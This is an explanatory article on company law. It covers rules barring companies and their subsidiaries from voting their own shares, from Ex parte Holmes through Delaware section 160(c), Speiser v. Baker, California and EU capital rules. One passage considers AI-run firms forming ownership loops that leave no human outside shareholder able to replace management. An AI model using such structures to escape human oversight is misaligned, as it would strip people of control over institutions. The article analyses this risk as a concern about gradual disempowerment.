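# Legal limits on reciprocal voting and on subsidiaries voting their parent's shares

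## Why a company may not vote its own shares

A company's shareholders elect its directors, who run the business or appoint the people who do. A company can own shares in other companies and, where the law lets it buy back shares it has issued, in itself. If directors could vote the shares their company holds in itself, they could help elect themselves. Company law in many countries therefore stops a company from voting its own shares. Many legal systems extend the ban to shares held by companies that the issuer controls, and some extend it to shares held by companies in which the issuer only has a large stake. Legislators and judges developed these rules with human managers in mind, but the rules now also bear on whether firms run by AI systems could own one another to the point where nobody outside the group has any say.

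### Shares, votes and boards

A share is a bundle of rights in a company. Iwai (1999), in *Persons, Things and Corporations*, divides these into participatory rights, chiefly the vote, and pecuniary rights, such as the dividend. A share is not a piece of the company's property. In Iwai's example, a shareholder who takes a gadget from the company's factory faces arrest for theft, because the gadget belongs to the company, which the law treats as a person able to own things. The shareholder owns only a fraction of the company. Ownership therefore has two layers, with shareholders owning the company and the company owning its assets. Those assets can include shares in other companies and, in principle, the company's own shares.

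The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act Providing a General Corporation Law* of 1899, the ancestor of the statute that governs many of the largest American companies today, set out typical election rules. Shareholders elected a board of at least three directors at an annual meeting. They had one vote for each share and could vote by proxy, which meant authorising someone else in writing to vote for them. The board managed the company's ordinary business, and the shareholders' power was mostly the power to replace the board.

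When a company owns shares, someone has to decide how to vote them. *The Annotated Code of the Public General Laws of Maryland* (1939), for instance, gave that decision to the company's president or a vice-president, or to a proxy appointed by one of them, unless the by-laws or the board provided otherwise. The company's managers, rather than its own shareholders, therefore control those votes, and nearly every difficulty in this area of law comes from that control.

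*Own shares*, which American lawyers also call treasury shares, are shares that a company has issued and then bought back and kept. A *subsidiary* is a company that another company, its *parent*, controls, though each statute defines control in its own way. Two companies have a *reciprocal holding* when each owns shares in the other, whether or not either controls the other. A company that owns shares in another may normally use them as any owner would. The Delaware Code's *Powers respecting securities of other corporations or entities* (2012), for example, gives it "all the rights, powers and privileges of ownership". A *voting bar* is an exception under which nobody can vote a share while a given holder owns it. The share remains property and carries a vote again once someone else buys it.

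### What the bar does to an election

Suppose a company has 100 shares, with one vote each, and buys back 30 of them. Other people hold the remaining 70. Some of these shareholders want to replace the board, and the election is between the board's candidates and theirs.

Suppose a company holds 30 of its own 100 shares. If the directors may vote those 30, their opponents need 51 of the other 70 to win, or about 73 per cent, while the directors need only 20 to stay in office. If the law bars the 30 shares from voting, the opponents need 36 of the 70, a bare majority.

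The second result depends on the law excluding the barred shares from the total as well as stopping the directors from voting them. If the total stayed at 100, the opponents would still need 51. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1701.47* expressly excludes shares that a company may not vote from the outstanding shares used to compute its voting power.

The effect grows quickly with the size of the buyback. If the company owns a fraction *t* of its shares and the directors vote them, opponents need more than 1/(2(1 − *t*)) of the remaining shares to outvote them. That is about 56 per cent when the company owns a tenth of its shares and 71 per cent when it owns three tenths. The figure of 73 per cent in the example comes from rounding up to whole shares. If the company owns half, opponents would need more than all the remaining shares, so no vote can remove the board. The directors can reach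 this position without spending their own money, because the company buys the shares with money in which the opponents also have an interest.

### From *Ex parte Holmes* to the first statutes

American judges barred companies from voting their own shares before legislators did. The earliest reported decision is the New York Supreme Court's *Ex parte Holmes*, from 1826. The Tradesmen's Insurance Company of New York had much of its money in a bank in Hoboken, New Jersey, whose president sat on the insurer's finance committee. According to affidavits that the directors' side read to the court, the committee's seven members had obtained a majority of the insurer's stock for themselves and pledged most or all of it to the bank. When the directors discovered where the company's money was, they feared losing it and accepted 1,582 of the company's own shares from the bank to settle $79,100 of what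 the bank owed. Three trustees held the shares for the company. At the next election, two of them voted the shares over the third's dissent, and eleven directors won their seats because of those votes.

The judges held that nobody could vote the stock while trustees held it for the company. Counsel for the directors had a respectable argument for allowing the vote, because no statute or earlier case forbade it and an act of 1825 told election inspectors to accept votes from whoever appeared as holder in the company's transfer books. The judges conceded that the act, read literally, was broad enough to cover trustees, but these trustees held for the company itself. If such stock carried any vote, they reasoned, it would presumably belong to the stockholders in proportion to their interests. They accepted that the company might take its own shares out of necessity, as it had here, but good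 faith did not make the vote valid. They objected to officers using company-owned stock in elections and so "securing themselves against the possibility of removal". They set aside the election of the eleven and ordered a new one, but awarded no costs because the question was new.

The proportional vote that the judges mentioned gives the same result as the bar they imposed. In the example above, dividing the 30 votes among the 70 remaining shares gives each of those shares 10/7 of a vote, so a group with 36 shares casts a little over 51 votes out of 100. Under the bar, the group casts 36 of 70 votes, which is the same percentage, and no one has to poll the shareholders on how the company should vote.

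The same court soon had to decide how far the principle went. In *Ex parte Willocks* (1827), it held that a person who pledges shares as security for a loan may go on voting them. It distinguished *Holmes* as a case in which strict reliance on the transfer books could have let directors "control the election through the funds of the institution". In the New York Supreme Court's *Ex parte Desdoity* (1828), thirteen directors lost their seats because their election had depended on 751 shares of company stock. This time the judges saw no use in a new election and seated the rival candidates, who had a large majority of the votes on the outstanding stock. A few years after *Holmes*, *In re Barker* confirmed that a father could vote 35 shares he held in trust for his minor children. Chief Justice Savage explained that the objection in *Holmes* was that the company owned the stock and its officers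 controlled it, not that a trustee held it. From early on, then, the rule depended on who really owned the shares and who controlled the votes, and the name in the register was not decisive.

William Howard Taft, then an Ohio trial judge and later president and chief justice of the United States, explained the reasoning concisely in 1888 by comparing the vote with the dividend. *Speiser v. Baker* (1987), a Delaware Court of Chancery decision about shares held through a related company, quotes him from *Allen v. De Lagerberger*. When a company pays a dividend on shares it owns, the money goes into its own treasury and every shareholder benefits equally. The vote can't be shared in that way because somebody has to cast it, and if the directors do, the power is no longer spread equally among the owners. Taft wrote that allowing this would be "entrusting to persons in power the means of keeping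 themselves in power".

By then courts in California, Louisiana and Massachusetts had dealt with similar schemes, in which a company might use a trustee, an agent or a pledge. None of these cases involved a subsidiary. As the Delaware Court of Chancery explained in *Speiser*, for most of the century the law did not usually let one company hold shares in another. New Jersey changed that in 1889 according to Iwai, or in 1896 according to the Court of Chancery, and Delaware followed in 1899.

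Legislators meanwhile wrote the judges' rule into the general incorporation laws, which let people form a company without a special act of the legislature. Delaware's 1883 act contained the prohibition, as did the 1899 act that replaced it. Section 24 of the 1899 act provided that shares of the corporation belonging to the corporation "shall not be voted upon directly or indirectly". Its drafters had borrowed heavily from New Jersey, and section 38 of New Jersey's 1896 act, which the Supreme Court of New Jersey (1905) quoted in full, has almost the same words. Maryland's 1939 code had a similar ban, with an exception for shares that a company holds as trustee, executor or guardian, if its charter lets it do so. For example, a trust company may hold its own shares as part of a dead customer's estate, and those shares are not the company's property in the sense that worried the New York judges.

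### Entrenchment and capital

The cases so far rest on one concern, *entrenchment*, in which managers use the company's own resources to keep themselves in office. Directors do wrong when they use the company's money to acquire a dominant vote without the shareholders' agreement. Unequal voting power is not wrong in itself. As Chancellor Allen observed in *Speiser*, shareholders who want to give some holders a dominant vote have ways to do it.

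Company law also restricts own shares for a separate reason, *capital maintenance*. These rules prevent the money shareholders paid in from being returned to them or counted twice, mainly to protect creditors. Suppose the company in the example raised $1,000 by selling its 100 shares at $10 each, and then spent $300 buying back 30. The assets available to its creditors would fall from $1,000 to $700. The 30 shares it now holds do not make up the difference, because they are claims on the company itself. They add nothing for creditors who already have claims on it, and they become worthless if it fails.

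Delaware's 1899 act dealt with voting in section 24 and with protecting the company's capital in sections 15 and 18. Section 15 barred a corporation from buying or holding its own stock unless it had to do so to prevent loss on an existing debt. Section 18 barred it from returning any part of its capital to stockholders except as the act allowed. Directors who broke this rule were personally liable for six years to the company and, if it dissolved or became insolvent, to its creditors.

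The limits on a company buying its own shares and the ban on voting them address different problems. A company with large accumulated profits can buy its own voting shares without touching the paid-in capital on which creditors rely, but its directors would gain votes if the law let them vote those shares. Using paid-in capital to buy back nonvoting shares harms creditors but doesn't affect the next election. In *Holmes*, the insurer took its own shares to avoid a loss on a debt, the one purpose that section 15 would later permit. The judges did not object to the acquisition, but they refused to let the shares be voted.

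A rule against entrenchment bars the company from voting its own shares but can still let the company own them, regardless of what they cost or which fund paid for them. A rule to protect capital limits how many shares the company may buy, with what money, and how long it may hold them. When legislators extend a rule against entrenchment to related companies, they have to consider who controls the votes. When they extend a rule to protect capital, they have to consider whose money ended up in the shares, including money that European law treats as double-counted between a parent and its subsidiary.

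The rules on buying a company's own shares and the rules on voting them have also changed separately. Delaware has dropped the near-ban in section 15, and the Delaware Code's *Corporation's powers respecting ownership, voting, etc., of its own stock* (2024) now lets every corporation buy and hold its own shares, subject to a proviso, but still bars it from voting them. Iwai, writing in the late 1990s, described German and French law as still prohibiting buybacks in principle, Britain as having allowed them on conditions since 1980, and Japan as having partly lifted its ban in 1995. He found that where the law allowed buybacks, the repurchased shares generally lost their votes. Countries have relaxed the limits on buying much more readily than the limit on voting, which suggests that the worry about entrenchment does not depend on the worry about creditors.

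### Ownership loops

If the law barred a company only from voting shares it owned in itself, two companies could easily avoid the bar by owning each other's shares. Suppose companies A and B have 100 shares each, and each owns 60 of the other's. Neither owns any of its own shares, but A's board decides how A votes in B, and B's board decides how B votes in A. The two boards can therefore re-elect each other every year, and the people who hold the other 40 shares in each company can never outvote them. Iwai uses such a pair to argue that companies can in effect own themselves, each through the other, and become "free from the control of any human beings".

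An *ownership loop* is a chain or group of companies whose shareholdings lead back to the companies themselves. An *outside shareholder* is a shareholder that is not a member of the loop. In a *majority-closed loop*, such as the one A and B form, the members together hold more than half of the votes in each member, counted before any voting bar applies, and some outside shareholders remain. In a *fully closed loop*, the members together hold all the shares of each member, as A and B would if each owned all 100 of the other's shares.

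A voting bar has different effects in the two cases. If the law bars the 60 votes in the majority-closed case, the holders of the other 40 shares elect the board, and 21 of those shares are enough. If it bars all 100 votes in the fully closed case, nobody is left to vote. Whether the law bars these votes depends on how it treats shares that belong to another company. Some statutes use a *control test*, which bars the vote when the issuing company controls the holder of its shares. Others use a *threshold test*, which bars the vote when the issuing company owns more than a set fraction of the holder, even if it does not control the holder.

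Loops of this kind left human managers in charge. Iwai set aside the fact that a company can act only through people, but that assumption no longer looks safe. An *AI-run firm* here means a legal entity in which an AI system makes the business decisions, including how to vote the shares the entity owns. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that owners could hand even the broad oversight of a business to machines. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that as AI replaces human labour and thought, it can weaken the means by which people keep large institutions answerable to them. It names voting and consumer choice as explicit controls of this sort. Shareholder votes belong on the same list, since they are one of the few ways people can replace a firm's management. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers the objection that companies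 built around AIs would speed up disempowerment, and answers largely that humans will still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. A shareholder vote can remove a single firm's management without new legislation, but only if somebody outside the loop still holds shares whose votes count.

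## Delaware's rule on shares held by a subsidiary

Delaware uses a control test, which is in section 160(c) of its General Corporation Law. Under the Delaware Code, a corporation's shares carry no vote, and do not count toward a quorum, while they belong to any of these holders:

- the corporation itself;
- another corporation, if the issuing corporation holds, "directly or indirectly", a majority of the shares entitled to vote in the election of that other corporation's directors;
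- any other entity, if the issuing corporation holds a majority of its voting power or otherwise controls it. One example is a limited liability company (LLC), a business form that runs mostly on its own operating agreement and has members in place of shareholders.

The one exception is stock that a corporation holds in a fiduciary capacity, meaning on behalf of someone whose interests it must serve.

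If companies A and B each own 60 of the other's 100 shares, Delaware's rule should probably bar both from voting those shares. It appears to do so on a quick reading, but the wording alone is not enough, and a court would have to interpret it to reach that result.

### How the ban came to cover subsidiaries

The early statutes barred votes on shares "belonging to" the corporation. Once one company could own another, a board could have a subsidiary buy the parent's shares and argue that they belonged to the subsidiary, which the law treats as a separate person.

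Chief Justice Gummere dealt with an arrangement of this kind in the New Jersey case *O'Connor v. International Silver Co* (1905). Soon after its formation in 1902, the United States Silver Corporation bought about 90,000 common shares and 5,000 preferred shares of the International Silver Company. International then bought all the stock of United States Silver. An owner of 400 International shares sued to stop either company from voting the International shares held by United States Silver at International's next annual meeting.

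Gummere barred both companies from voting the block without deciding which of them owned it. New Jersey law required every director to own stock in the company, so United States Silver's directors lost their seats when International bought all its stock. Its president had to be a director, so that office was vacant too, and nobody was left who could lawfully cast a vote for the company. International could not vote the block either. If United States Silver still owned it, International had no right to vote it, because only owners could vote (apart from some lenders holding stock as security). If International now owned it, the statute barred the vote. All eleven judges agreed.

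This reasoning depended on International owning every share of its subsidiary. If International had left each of the subsidiary's directors a genuine share, they would have kept their seats, and the argument that nobody could act for the subsidiary would have failed.

The Delaware Court of Chancery interpreted the voting ban more broadly in *Italo Petroleum Corp. v. Producers Oil Corp.* (1934), a case it later discussed in *Speiser v. Baker*. A subsidiary that was 99 per cent owned by its parent held shares in the parent. The statute, little changed since 1899, barred anyone from voting "directly or indirectly" on shares belonging to the corporation. Chancellor Wolcott applied "directly or indirectly" to ownership as well as voting, so the subsidiary's shares in the parent belonged indirectly to the parent itself. He thought the opposite view meant "carrying the doctrine of distinct corporate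 entity to an unreasonable extreme". The people in charge of the parent dictated how the subsidiary voted, and they would have counted those votes in their own favour.

The court in *Italo* did not decide how large a parent's stake had to be. In 1967 the legislature set the threshold at a majority of the subsidiary's shares entitled to vote. One commentator, Folk, said this wrote *Italo* into the statute. Chancellor Allen, who decided *Speiser*, thought the change did "something more". Once a parent held a majority of the votes in a subsidiary, the law treated the subsidiary's shares in the parent as the parent's own, and a challenger no longer had to prove domination.

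The 1967 text omitted the words "directly or indirectly". Read literally, it allowed a parent to avoid the rule by putting a wholly owned company between itself and the subsidiary that held its shares, because the parent could then say that it held no shares in that subsidiary. The legislature restored the words in 1970.

The Delaware General Assembly most recently extended the rule in *SB 113* (2021), which added entities other than corporations. The old text mentioned only corporations as holders. Ayres, Zeberkiewicz and Seraydarian (2021) pointed out in *Proposed Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* that leaving out other entities would frustrate the statute's purpose. The bill passed the Senate 21–0 and the House 40–0, and it took effect on 1 August 2021.

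Legislators have not changed the voting rule since. The Delaware General Assembly amended section 160 again in 2023, but that change concerned subsection (b), on a corporation's right to resell shares it has bought back. Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) lists changes only to sections 242, 275 and 312. The Delaware Code's *Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights*, the official text of the subchapter containing section 160, still applies the rule to the same three kinds of holder.

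### What the words cover

The majority test applies to A's stake in B, regardless of how many A shares B holds. B cannot vote any of its A shares if A holds a majority of the votes in B, but it can vote all of them if A holds 45 per cent and does not control B in any other way.

"Majority" means more than half, so the rule does not apply to a holding of exactly half or less. If A and B each own 50 of the other's 100 shares, both boards may vote those shares. The outside shareholders of each company can then at best tie the vote, which will generally leave the sitting directors in office. If A and B each own 45 shares, opponents of A's board need 51 of the 55 shares in outside hands, or about 93 per cent, so they have little more than a theoretical chance of winning. A control test restricts neither pair, which is the main argument for also having a threshold test.

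The majority must consist of shares "entitled to vote in the election of directors", so it is measured by votes, regardless of the money invested. A corporation could supply nearly all of another's capital in exchange for nonvoting stock and hold no votes in it, or supply very little and hold most of the votes. Counting votes is sensible because the concern is who picks the people who vote the parent's shares. It also gives planners room to structure companies around the rule, because a company's charter can divide its votes and its profits in quite different proportions.

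The words "directly or indirectly" bring in holdings through other companies, but the subsection gives no method for measuring them. Suppose A owns 60 per cent of a middle company, M, and M owns 60 per cent of B. One method multiplies the two stakes, which gives A an indirect interest of 36 per cent in B, less than a majority. The other treats A as indirectly holding M's whole stake, because A's board can choose M's board, which casts 60 per cent of the votes in B. Under the second method, B may not vote any A shares. This method fits the purpose of the rule much better, since the 36 per cent figure measures A's share in B's profits, not its power over B's board. If A owns all of M, the two methods give the same answer.

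Barred shares also do not count toward a *quorum*, the minimum number of shares that must take part for a meeting to be valid. Suppose a company has 100 shares, a subsidiary holds 42 of them, and a quorum is a majority. If the 42 counted, the board would need only nine other shares to reach a quorum. If the 42 were included in the total but the subsidiary stayed away, outside shareholders would need 51 of the remaining 58 to hold a valid meeting. Excluding the barred shares from the total makes the quorum 30 of the 58.

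Delaware's exception, like Maryland's, lets a corporation vote its own stock when it holds that stock as a fiduciary, as when a bank is trustee for a family. The Delaware Code's *Voting rights of fiduciaries, pledgors and joint owners of stock* (2016) gives fiduciaries the right to vote the stock they hold, and section 160(c) preserves that right even when the stock is the bank's own. In 1967 the exception covered only a corporation voting its own stock, but it now covers "any corporation", so a subsidiary that is a trustee can also vote its parent's stock.

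Delaware's exception for shares held in a fiduciary capacity would not have helped the directors in *Ex parte Holmes*, because their trustees held the shares for the company itself. The exception still leaves a risk. When a bank holds its own shares in trust for a family, the bank's managers can end up voting on who manages the bank. They have a duty to vote in the family's interests, and Delaware relies on that duty instead of barring the vote.

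### *Speiser v. Baker*

In *Speiser v. Baker* (1987), the Delaware Court of Chancery had to decide how to treat a company that stays within the majority test but defeats its purpose. The only operating business involved was Health-Chem Corporation (Chem), which traded on the American Stock Exchange. The public held 40 per cent of Chem's stock, its president Marvin Speiser 10 per cent and Leon Baker 8 per cent. The other 42 per cent belonged to Health Med Corporation, which had no other substantial asset.

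Chem in turn owned 95 per cent of the equity in Health Med through a wholly owned subsidiary, Medallion. Medallion held this stake as preferred stock, which received 95 per cent of any dividends and could be converted at any time into common stock with 95 per cent of the votes. Until then, the preferred stock carried only about 9 per cent of the votes. The existing common stock carried the rest, and Speiser and Baker each owned half of it.

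The two men therefore had about 91 per cent of the votes in Health Med but only about 5 per cent of its equity. Health Med's 42 per cent of the votes in Chem, added to their own 18 per cent, gave them 60 per cent. Chancellor Allen wrote that the structure had been "carefully constructed" to let them control Chem with less than 35 per cent of its equity, and that it had worked for some years.

Speiser and Baker then fell out. Speiser's 10 per cent and Health Med's 42 per cent made a majority of Chem without Baker, so Speiser would control Chem if he controlled Health Med. The two men were Health Med's only directors, and each could prevent a shareholder meeting by staying away, because a quorum required a majority of each class of stock. Speiser sued to make Health Med hold its overdue annual meeting, where each man would have about 45.5 per cent of the votes. Medallion, of which Speiser was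 also president, would break the tie with its 9 per cent.

The Chancellor granted the order because Delaware shareholders have an almost absolute right to an annual meeting. But Baker had also asked for a declaration that Health Med could not vote its Chem stock. If he was right, winning control of Health Med would not give Speiser control of Chem.

Baker first argued that an unconditional right to convert into 95 per cent of the votes was already an indirect holding of those votes. Allen rejected this argument, so Speiser won on the majority test. Health Med's certificate of incorporation, which set out the rights of each class of stock, fixed which shares could vote and with what weight, and it gave Medallion about 9 per cent of the votes. Allen added that people plan their affairs around the exact terms of Delaware's corporation law and should generally be able to comply by meeting its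 literal demands.

He lost on the words "belonging to the corporation". Allen reasoned that the majority test only adds a restriction and gives nobody a right to vote shares that fall outside it, so a court must still ask whether the shares belong to the issuer in the ordinary sense of the rule. He considered "belonging to" too imprecise to have a plain literal meaning, so he interpreted it in light of the history from *Holmes* to *Italo*. He found no sign that the 1967 legislators meant to create a safe harbour for entrenchment through subsidiaries while leaving trustees, agents and other intermediaries under the general ban.

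Allen then gave reasons why Health Med's Chem stock could belong to Chem. Chem's 95 per cent interest in Health Med was not materially different from the 99 per cent in *Italo*. Accounting rules required Chem to record the shares as treasury shares, and he thought a company that did so would struggle to persuade a court that the shares weren't its own. Most importantly, Chem's capital had gone into a company whose only function was to control votes in Chem, and the sole effect was to "muffle the voice" of Chem's public shareholders.

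The opinion puts the public's voting power at 65.6 per cent once Health Med can no longer vote, but the holdings it gives imply 69 per cent. Without Health Med's 42 per cent, the public would have 40 of the remaining 58 votes. Rounding in the holdings can't explain the gap, since even the most favourable rounding gives 67.5 per cent.

The figure probably measures economic ownership. Speiser and Baker own 5 per cent of Health Med, which adds 2.1 points to their 18 per cent of Chem. The remaining 39.9 points of Health Med's stake belong economically to Chem itself and are excluded. The public then owns 40 of the remaining 60.1 points, or 66.6 per cent, and rounding could account for the difference from 65.6. This reading would also fit the statement that the two men owned less than 35 per cent of the equity.

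| Holder | Votes in Chem if Health Med votes | Votes in Chem if Health Med is barred | Economic interest in Chem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 40% | 69.0% | 66.6% |
| Speiser | 10% | 17.2% | 18.4% |
| Baker | 8% | 13.8% | 15.1% |
| Health Med | 42% | none | none |

The public goes from a minority to a clear majority on either calculation, so nothing in the decision depends on the discrepancy.

Allen also gave a ground that did not depend on section 160(c). Directors and officers owe a duty of loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders, and Delaware courts applying that duty consider whether the result is fair, even if the directors and officers technically complied with the law. Chem could have converted its preferred stock at any time and taken control of Health Med. On the facts Baker alleged, leaving the stock unconverted did not benefit Chem and kept Speiser in power. If Baker proved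 this, a court could order Chem to convert. Chem would then hold 95 per cent of the votes in Health Med, and Health Med could not vote its Chem shares even under Speiser's reading of the statute.

Allen was ruling on Speiser's motion to dismiss Baker's claim. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would justify a remedy. Allen denied the motion, which let the claim go forward but did not yet bar any votes. His reading of "belonging to" was necessary to one of his two grounds, so it is more than a passing remark. But he said only that a subsidiary's stock may belong to the issuer "in some circumstances", and the circumstances here were extreme. Chem held nearly all of the economic interest in Health Med, which existed only to vote. The same argument would be much harder to make against an operating company with customers, employees and a 45 per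 cent investor.

There is some tension in the opinion, because Speiser had satisfied the precise words of the statute, as Allen said planners should be able to do, and still risked losing. Reading the statute to cover Health Med leaves the exact limits of "belonging to" uncertain. That uncertainty seems acceptable when a company's only business is voting its parent's stock, because an honest planner has little reason to create such a company. It is less clearly acceptable the more the holder resembles a real business.

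The 2021 amendment bars an LLC from voting the stock of a corporation that "otherwise" controls it, but the paragraph on corporate holders still has only the majority test. A defendant could now argue that legislators chose not to apply a broader control test to corporations. The Delaware General Assembly's synopsis disclaims negative implications from the amendment, but only about non-corporate entities under other sections of the corporation law, so the disclaimer does not rule out this argument.

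The amendment probably left *Speiser* unchanged. Legislators described the amendment as a clarification, and the bar still covers shares that "belong to" the corporation itself. A challenger might argue that "any other entity" includes corporations, since the synopsis uses the phrase for both kinds of holder. But that reading would make the separate paragraph on corporations redundant, and Morris Nichols' *2021 Amendments to the DGCL and Delaware's Alternative Entity Statutes* presents the change as one about non-corporate entities.

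### When each company's bar depends on the other's

*Speiser* also helps with the pair A and B, which is difficult because the statute uses "entitled to vote" in both its test and its result. The analysis that follows is an inference from the statute's wording, not a court's holding.

1. B's 60 shares in A lose their votes if A holds a majority of the shares entitled to vote in B.
2. A owns 60 of B's 100 shares. If those 60 can vote, A has a majority, and the law bars B from voting in A.
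3. If the law bars A's 60 shares in B, the only shares still entitled to vote in B are the 40 that outsiders own. A holds none of these, so it has no majority, and B may vote its 60 shares in A.
4. The same steps apply with A and B exchanged.

On this reading, barring one company's block from voting removes the ground for barring the other's. The law cannot bar both blocks, because then neither company would hold any shares entitled to vote in the other, and neither bar would apply. It also cannot let both blocks vote, because then each company would hold a majority in the other, and both bars would apply. The only consistent outcome is to bar exactly one block, and the text gives no basis for choosing which.

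Barring only one block from voting would still do some good. If B cannot vote its shares in A, A's outside shareholders elect A's board, which votes 60 per cent of B. The two companies then become an ordinary parent and subsidiary, with A's outside shareholders in control. But B's outside shareholders cannot outvote A, and they could argue just as well that the law should have barred A's block instead and put them in control.

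The order of purchase might determine which company cannot vote its shares in the other. If A already controlled B when B began buying A's stock, B's shares in A would have carried no vote from the start, so B could never have acquired a majority of the shares entitled to vote in A. A court could reasonably find this approach attractive, but section 160(c) does not mention the order of purchase, and the approach would not help if A and B issued stock to each other on the same day.

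Longer circles have the same problem. Suppose A owns 60 per cent of B, B owns 60 per cent of C, and C owns 60 per cent of A. If a barred block also breaks the chain of indirect holdings that runs through it, the literal reading again bars exactly one block, which could now be any of three. The plaintiffs in the Best Lock shareholder litigation put a different theory to a Delaware court, according to an opinion that the Delaware Courts published in the case. They argued that whenever corporations form a circle of majority ownership, section 160(c) acts to "sterilize" the votes in all of them. A plaintiff's theory is not authority for the rule.

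The plaintiffs' result follows if a court uses each company's certificate of incorporation to decide which shares are "entitled to vote" under the majority test, before applying any bar on voting. Allen approached the phrase this way in *Speiser*, describing the stock entitled to vote as "technically defined in Health Med's certificate of incorporation". The certificates of A and B give every share one vote, so A holds 60 of the 100 votes in B, and B holds 60 of the 100 in A. Both holdings meet the test, so the law bars both from being voted, and the holders of the 40 outside shares in each company elect its board.

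The certificate reading gives one phrase two meanings in the same sentence. In the test it means entitled under the certificate, and in the result it means entitled after the statute is applied. Allen was also addressing a different problem, stock that might gain votes later, and did not need to consider stock that the statute itself might bar from voting. Still, the certificate reading seems clearly better. It gives the same answer whichever company a judge considers first, and anyone can apply it from public documents. The literal reading would make two-way control safer for managers than one-way control, which is hard to reconcile with a rule against entrenchment.

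If a court refused to read the phrase this way, challengers could rely instead on "belonging to" or on the duty of loyalty. Those arguments would be weaker here than in *Speiser*, because A's interest in B is 60 per cent rather than 95 and B may well have a real business of its own.

### Other American statutes

Section 612 of New York's Business Corporation Law is close to Delaware's rule. It bars votes on a corporation's shares if they belong to another corporation in which the issuer holds a majority of the shares entitled to vote for directors. The Model Business Corporation Act, a template that the American Bar Association drafts and many states adopt, used a similar majority test in the 1984 version of its section 7.21. That version applied "absent special circumstances", which gave courts some room to allow votes. Both texts measure the majority by shares entitled to vote, so the circularity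 in Delaware's rule can arise under them too.

California's rule is unusual. Under California's *Corporations Code section 703*, shares that belong to a corporation's subsidiary cannot vote "on any matter". As *Why A Delaware Corporation Can Not Be A Subsidiary Of A California Corporation* explains, the code normally defines a subsidiary as a corporation in which another holds more than 50 per cent of the voting power, but for this rule more than 25 per cent is enough. The rule is therefore a threshold test, and a stake of 26 per cent can meet it without bringing control. At that threshold, one company can be the subsidiary of up to three others.

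If two California corporations each own 30 per cent of the other, Delaware's majority test would leave both free to vote those shares, while California's lower threshold would stop both. A lower threshold does little, though, when a company separates its votes from its economic value. California's would not have stopped Health Med from voting, because Chem's 9 per cent of the votes was also below 25 per cent.

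California is also stricter than Delaware about fiduciaries. A corporation that holds its own shares as trustee cannot vote them on its own judgment, and neither can its subsidiary. They can vote the shares only if the person who set up the trust or its beneficiary has and uses a right to vote or give binding instructions. If there is another trustee not covered by the ban, that trustee can vote the shares alone. These rules address a risk that Delaware leaves to the trustee's duties, because the corporation's managers no longer choose how to vote.

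The definition has a serious gap, however, because "corporation" in the California code generally means a California corporation. A company from another state therefore cannot be a "subsidiary", and neither can an LLC. *Why A Delaware Corporation Can Not Be A Subsidiary Of A California Corporation* gives the example of a California corporation that holds all the votes in a Delaware company and 30 per cent of the votes in another California company. Both companies own stock in the first corporation. Read literally, section 703 bars the other California company from voting that stock but leaves the wholly owned Delaware company free to vote. A court that followed Allen's approach would try to avoid that result, but section 703(b) depends on a defined term, which leaves less room for interpretation than "belonging to".

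## European capital rules on controlled companies that hold their parent's shares

European rules, like American ones, govern whether a subsidiary may vote its parent's shares. Unlike the American rules, they are based on capital maintenance, so they also limit the subsidiary's ability to buy the shares and how long it may keep them.

### Capital without money

Suppose outside shareholders set up companies A and B, paying 100 in cash for 100 shares in each. A then pays its 100 to B for 100 new B shares, and B pays the same 100 back to A for 100 new A shares.

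| | Cash | Shares in the other company | Capital in the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A before | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| B before | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A after | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| B after | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The accounts now show 200 of new capital, but the two companies have exactly the cash they started with.

This matters because European law uses a company's share capital to limit its dividends. FAU's *Aktien- und GmbH-Recht* (2026), a set of German lecture slides, distinguishes share capital, which is in principle a fixed amount, from the company's assets, which rise and fall. A company may not pay a dividend that would take its net assets (its assets minus its debts) below its share capital plus any reserves it must keep. A creditor who sees capital of 200 in A may therefore expect a cushion of that size, but half of it is a claim on B, and half of B's own cushion is a claim on A.

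The weakness appears when one of them loses money. Each company owns half of the other, so with no debts, each is worth its cash plus half the other's value. Each starts with 100 in cash and is worth 200. If A loses 60 in cash, their values satisfy *A* = 40 + *B*/2 and *B* = 100 + *A*/2, which gives 120 for A and 160 for B. The cash loss of 60 therefore reduces the companies' combined net assets by 120.

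The companies can repeat the exchange with the same 100. After a second round, each has issued 300 shares and owns 200 of the other's. The outside shareholders still have their 100 shares in each company, but their fraction of the votes has fallen from all to a half after the first round and a third after the second. After *n* rounds it is 1/(*n* + 1), so nine rounds leave them with a tenth. The exchange inflates the capital and also creates circular ownership, at no cost to the two boards.

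Barring the companies from voting the shares would return control to the outside shareholders but would not change any of the figures in the table. To protect creditors, the law has to stop the companies from *subscribing* for the shares, which means taking new shares directly from the issuer.

Buying existing shares does a different kind of damage. Suppose A owns all of B, and B buys existing A shares from an outside shareholder for 100. The money goes to that shareholder, just as if A had bought the shares itself. Cahn's study of German law, *Eigene Aktien und gegenseitige Beteiligungen* (2006), explains that A's indirect ownership of B's real assets has become an indirect interest in A itself, which is not worth as much to A. Cahn adds that A's board could also use B to cast votes, buy out shareholders it dislikes or manipulate the share price. A voting bar prevents only the first of these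 abuses and does not address the loss of assets.

### The directive's rules on own shares

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2017/1132* sets the common rules. A directive requires member states to achieve a result through their own legislation, so it often lets them choose how.

Article 59 bars a company from subscribing for its own shares. Under Article 60, states may let it buy existing shares. The shareholders' meeting must ordinarily authorise the purchases, for five years at most. The shares must be fully paid up, and the purchases may not take the company's net assets below the floor. States may also cap the holding, but not at less than 10 per cent of the capital. A company that breaks these rules has a year to sell the shares, after which it must cancel any it still holds.

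Article 63 applies for as long as a company holds its own shares, and their votes "must in any event be suspended". If the balance sheet lists the shares as an asset, the company must also record a reserve of the same amount that it cannot distribute. A company that spends 300 on its own shares and lists them at 300 can therefore distribute 300 less. The directive lets each state decide whether the shares lose other rights as well.

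Cahn (2007), in *Die Auswirkungen der Kapitaländerungsrichtlinie auf den Erwerb eigener Aktien*, describes a 2006 amendment intended to let states relax the limits on share purchases. The suspension of votes remained compulsory.

### Shares in a controlled company's hands

Article 67 extends these rules to subsidiaries. It applies when a public company, directly or indirectly, holds a majority of the votes in another company or can exercise a dominant influence on it. If that other company subscribes for, buys or holds the public company's shares, the law treats the public company as having done so itself.

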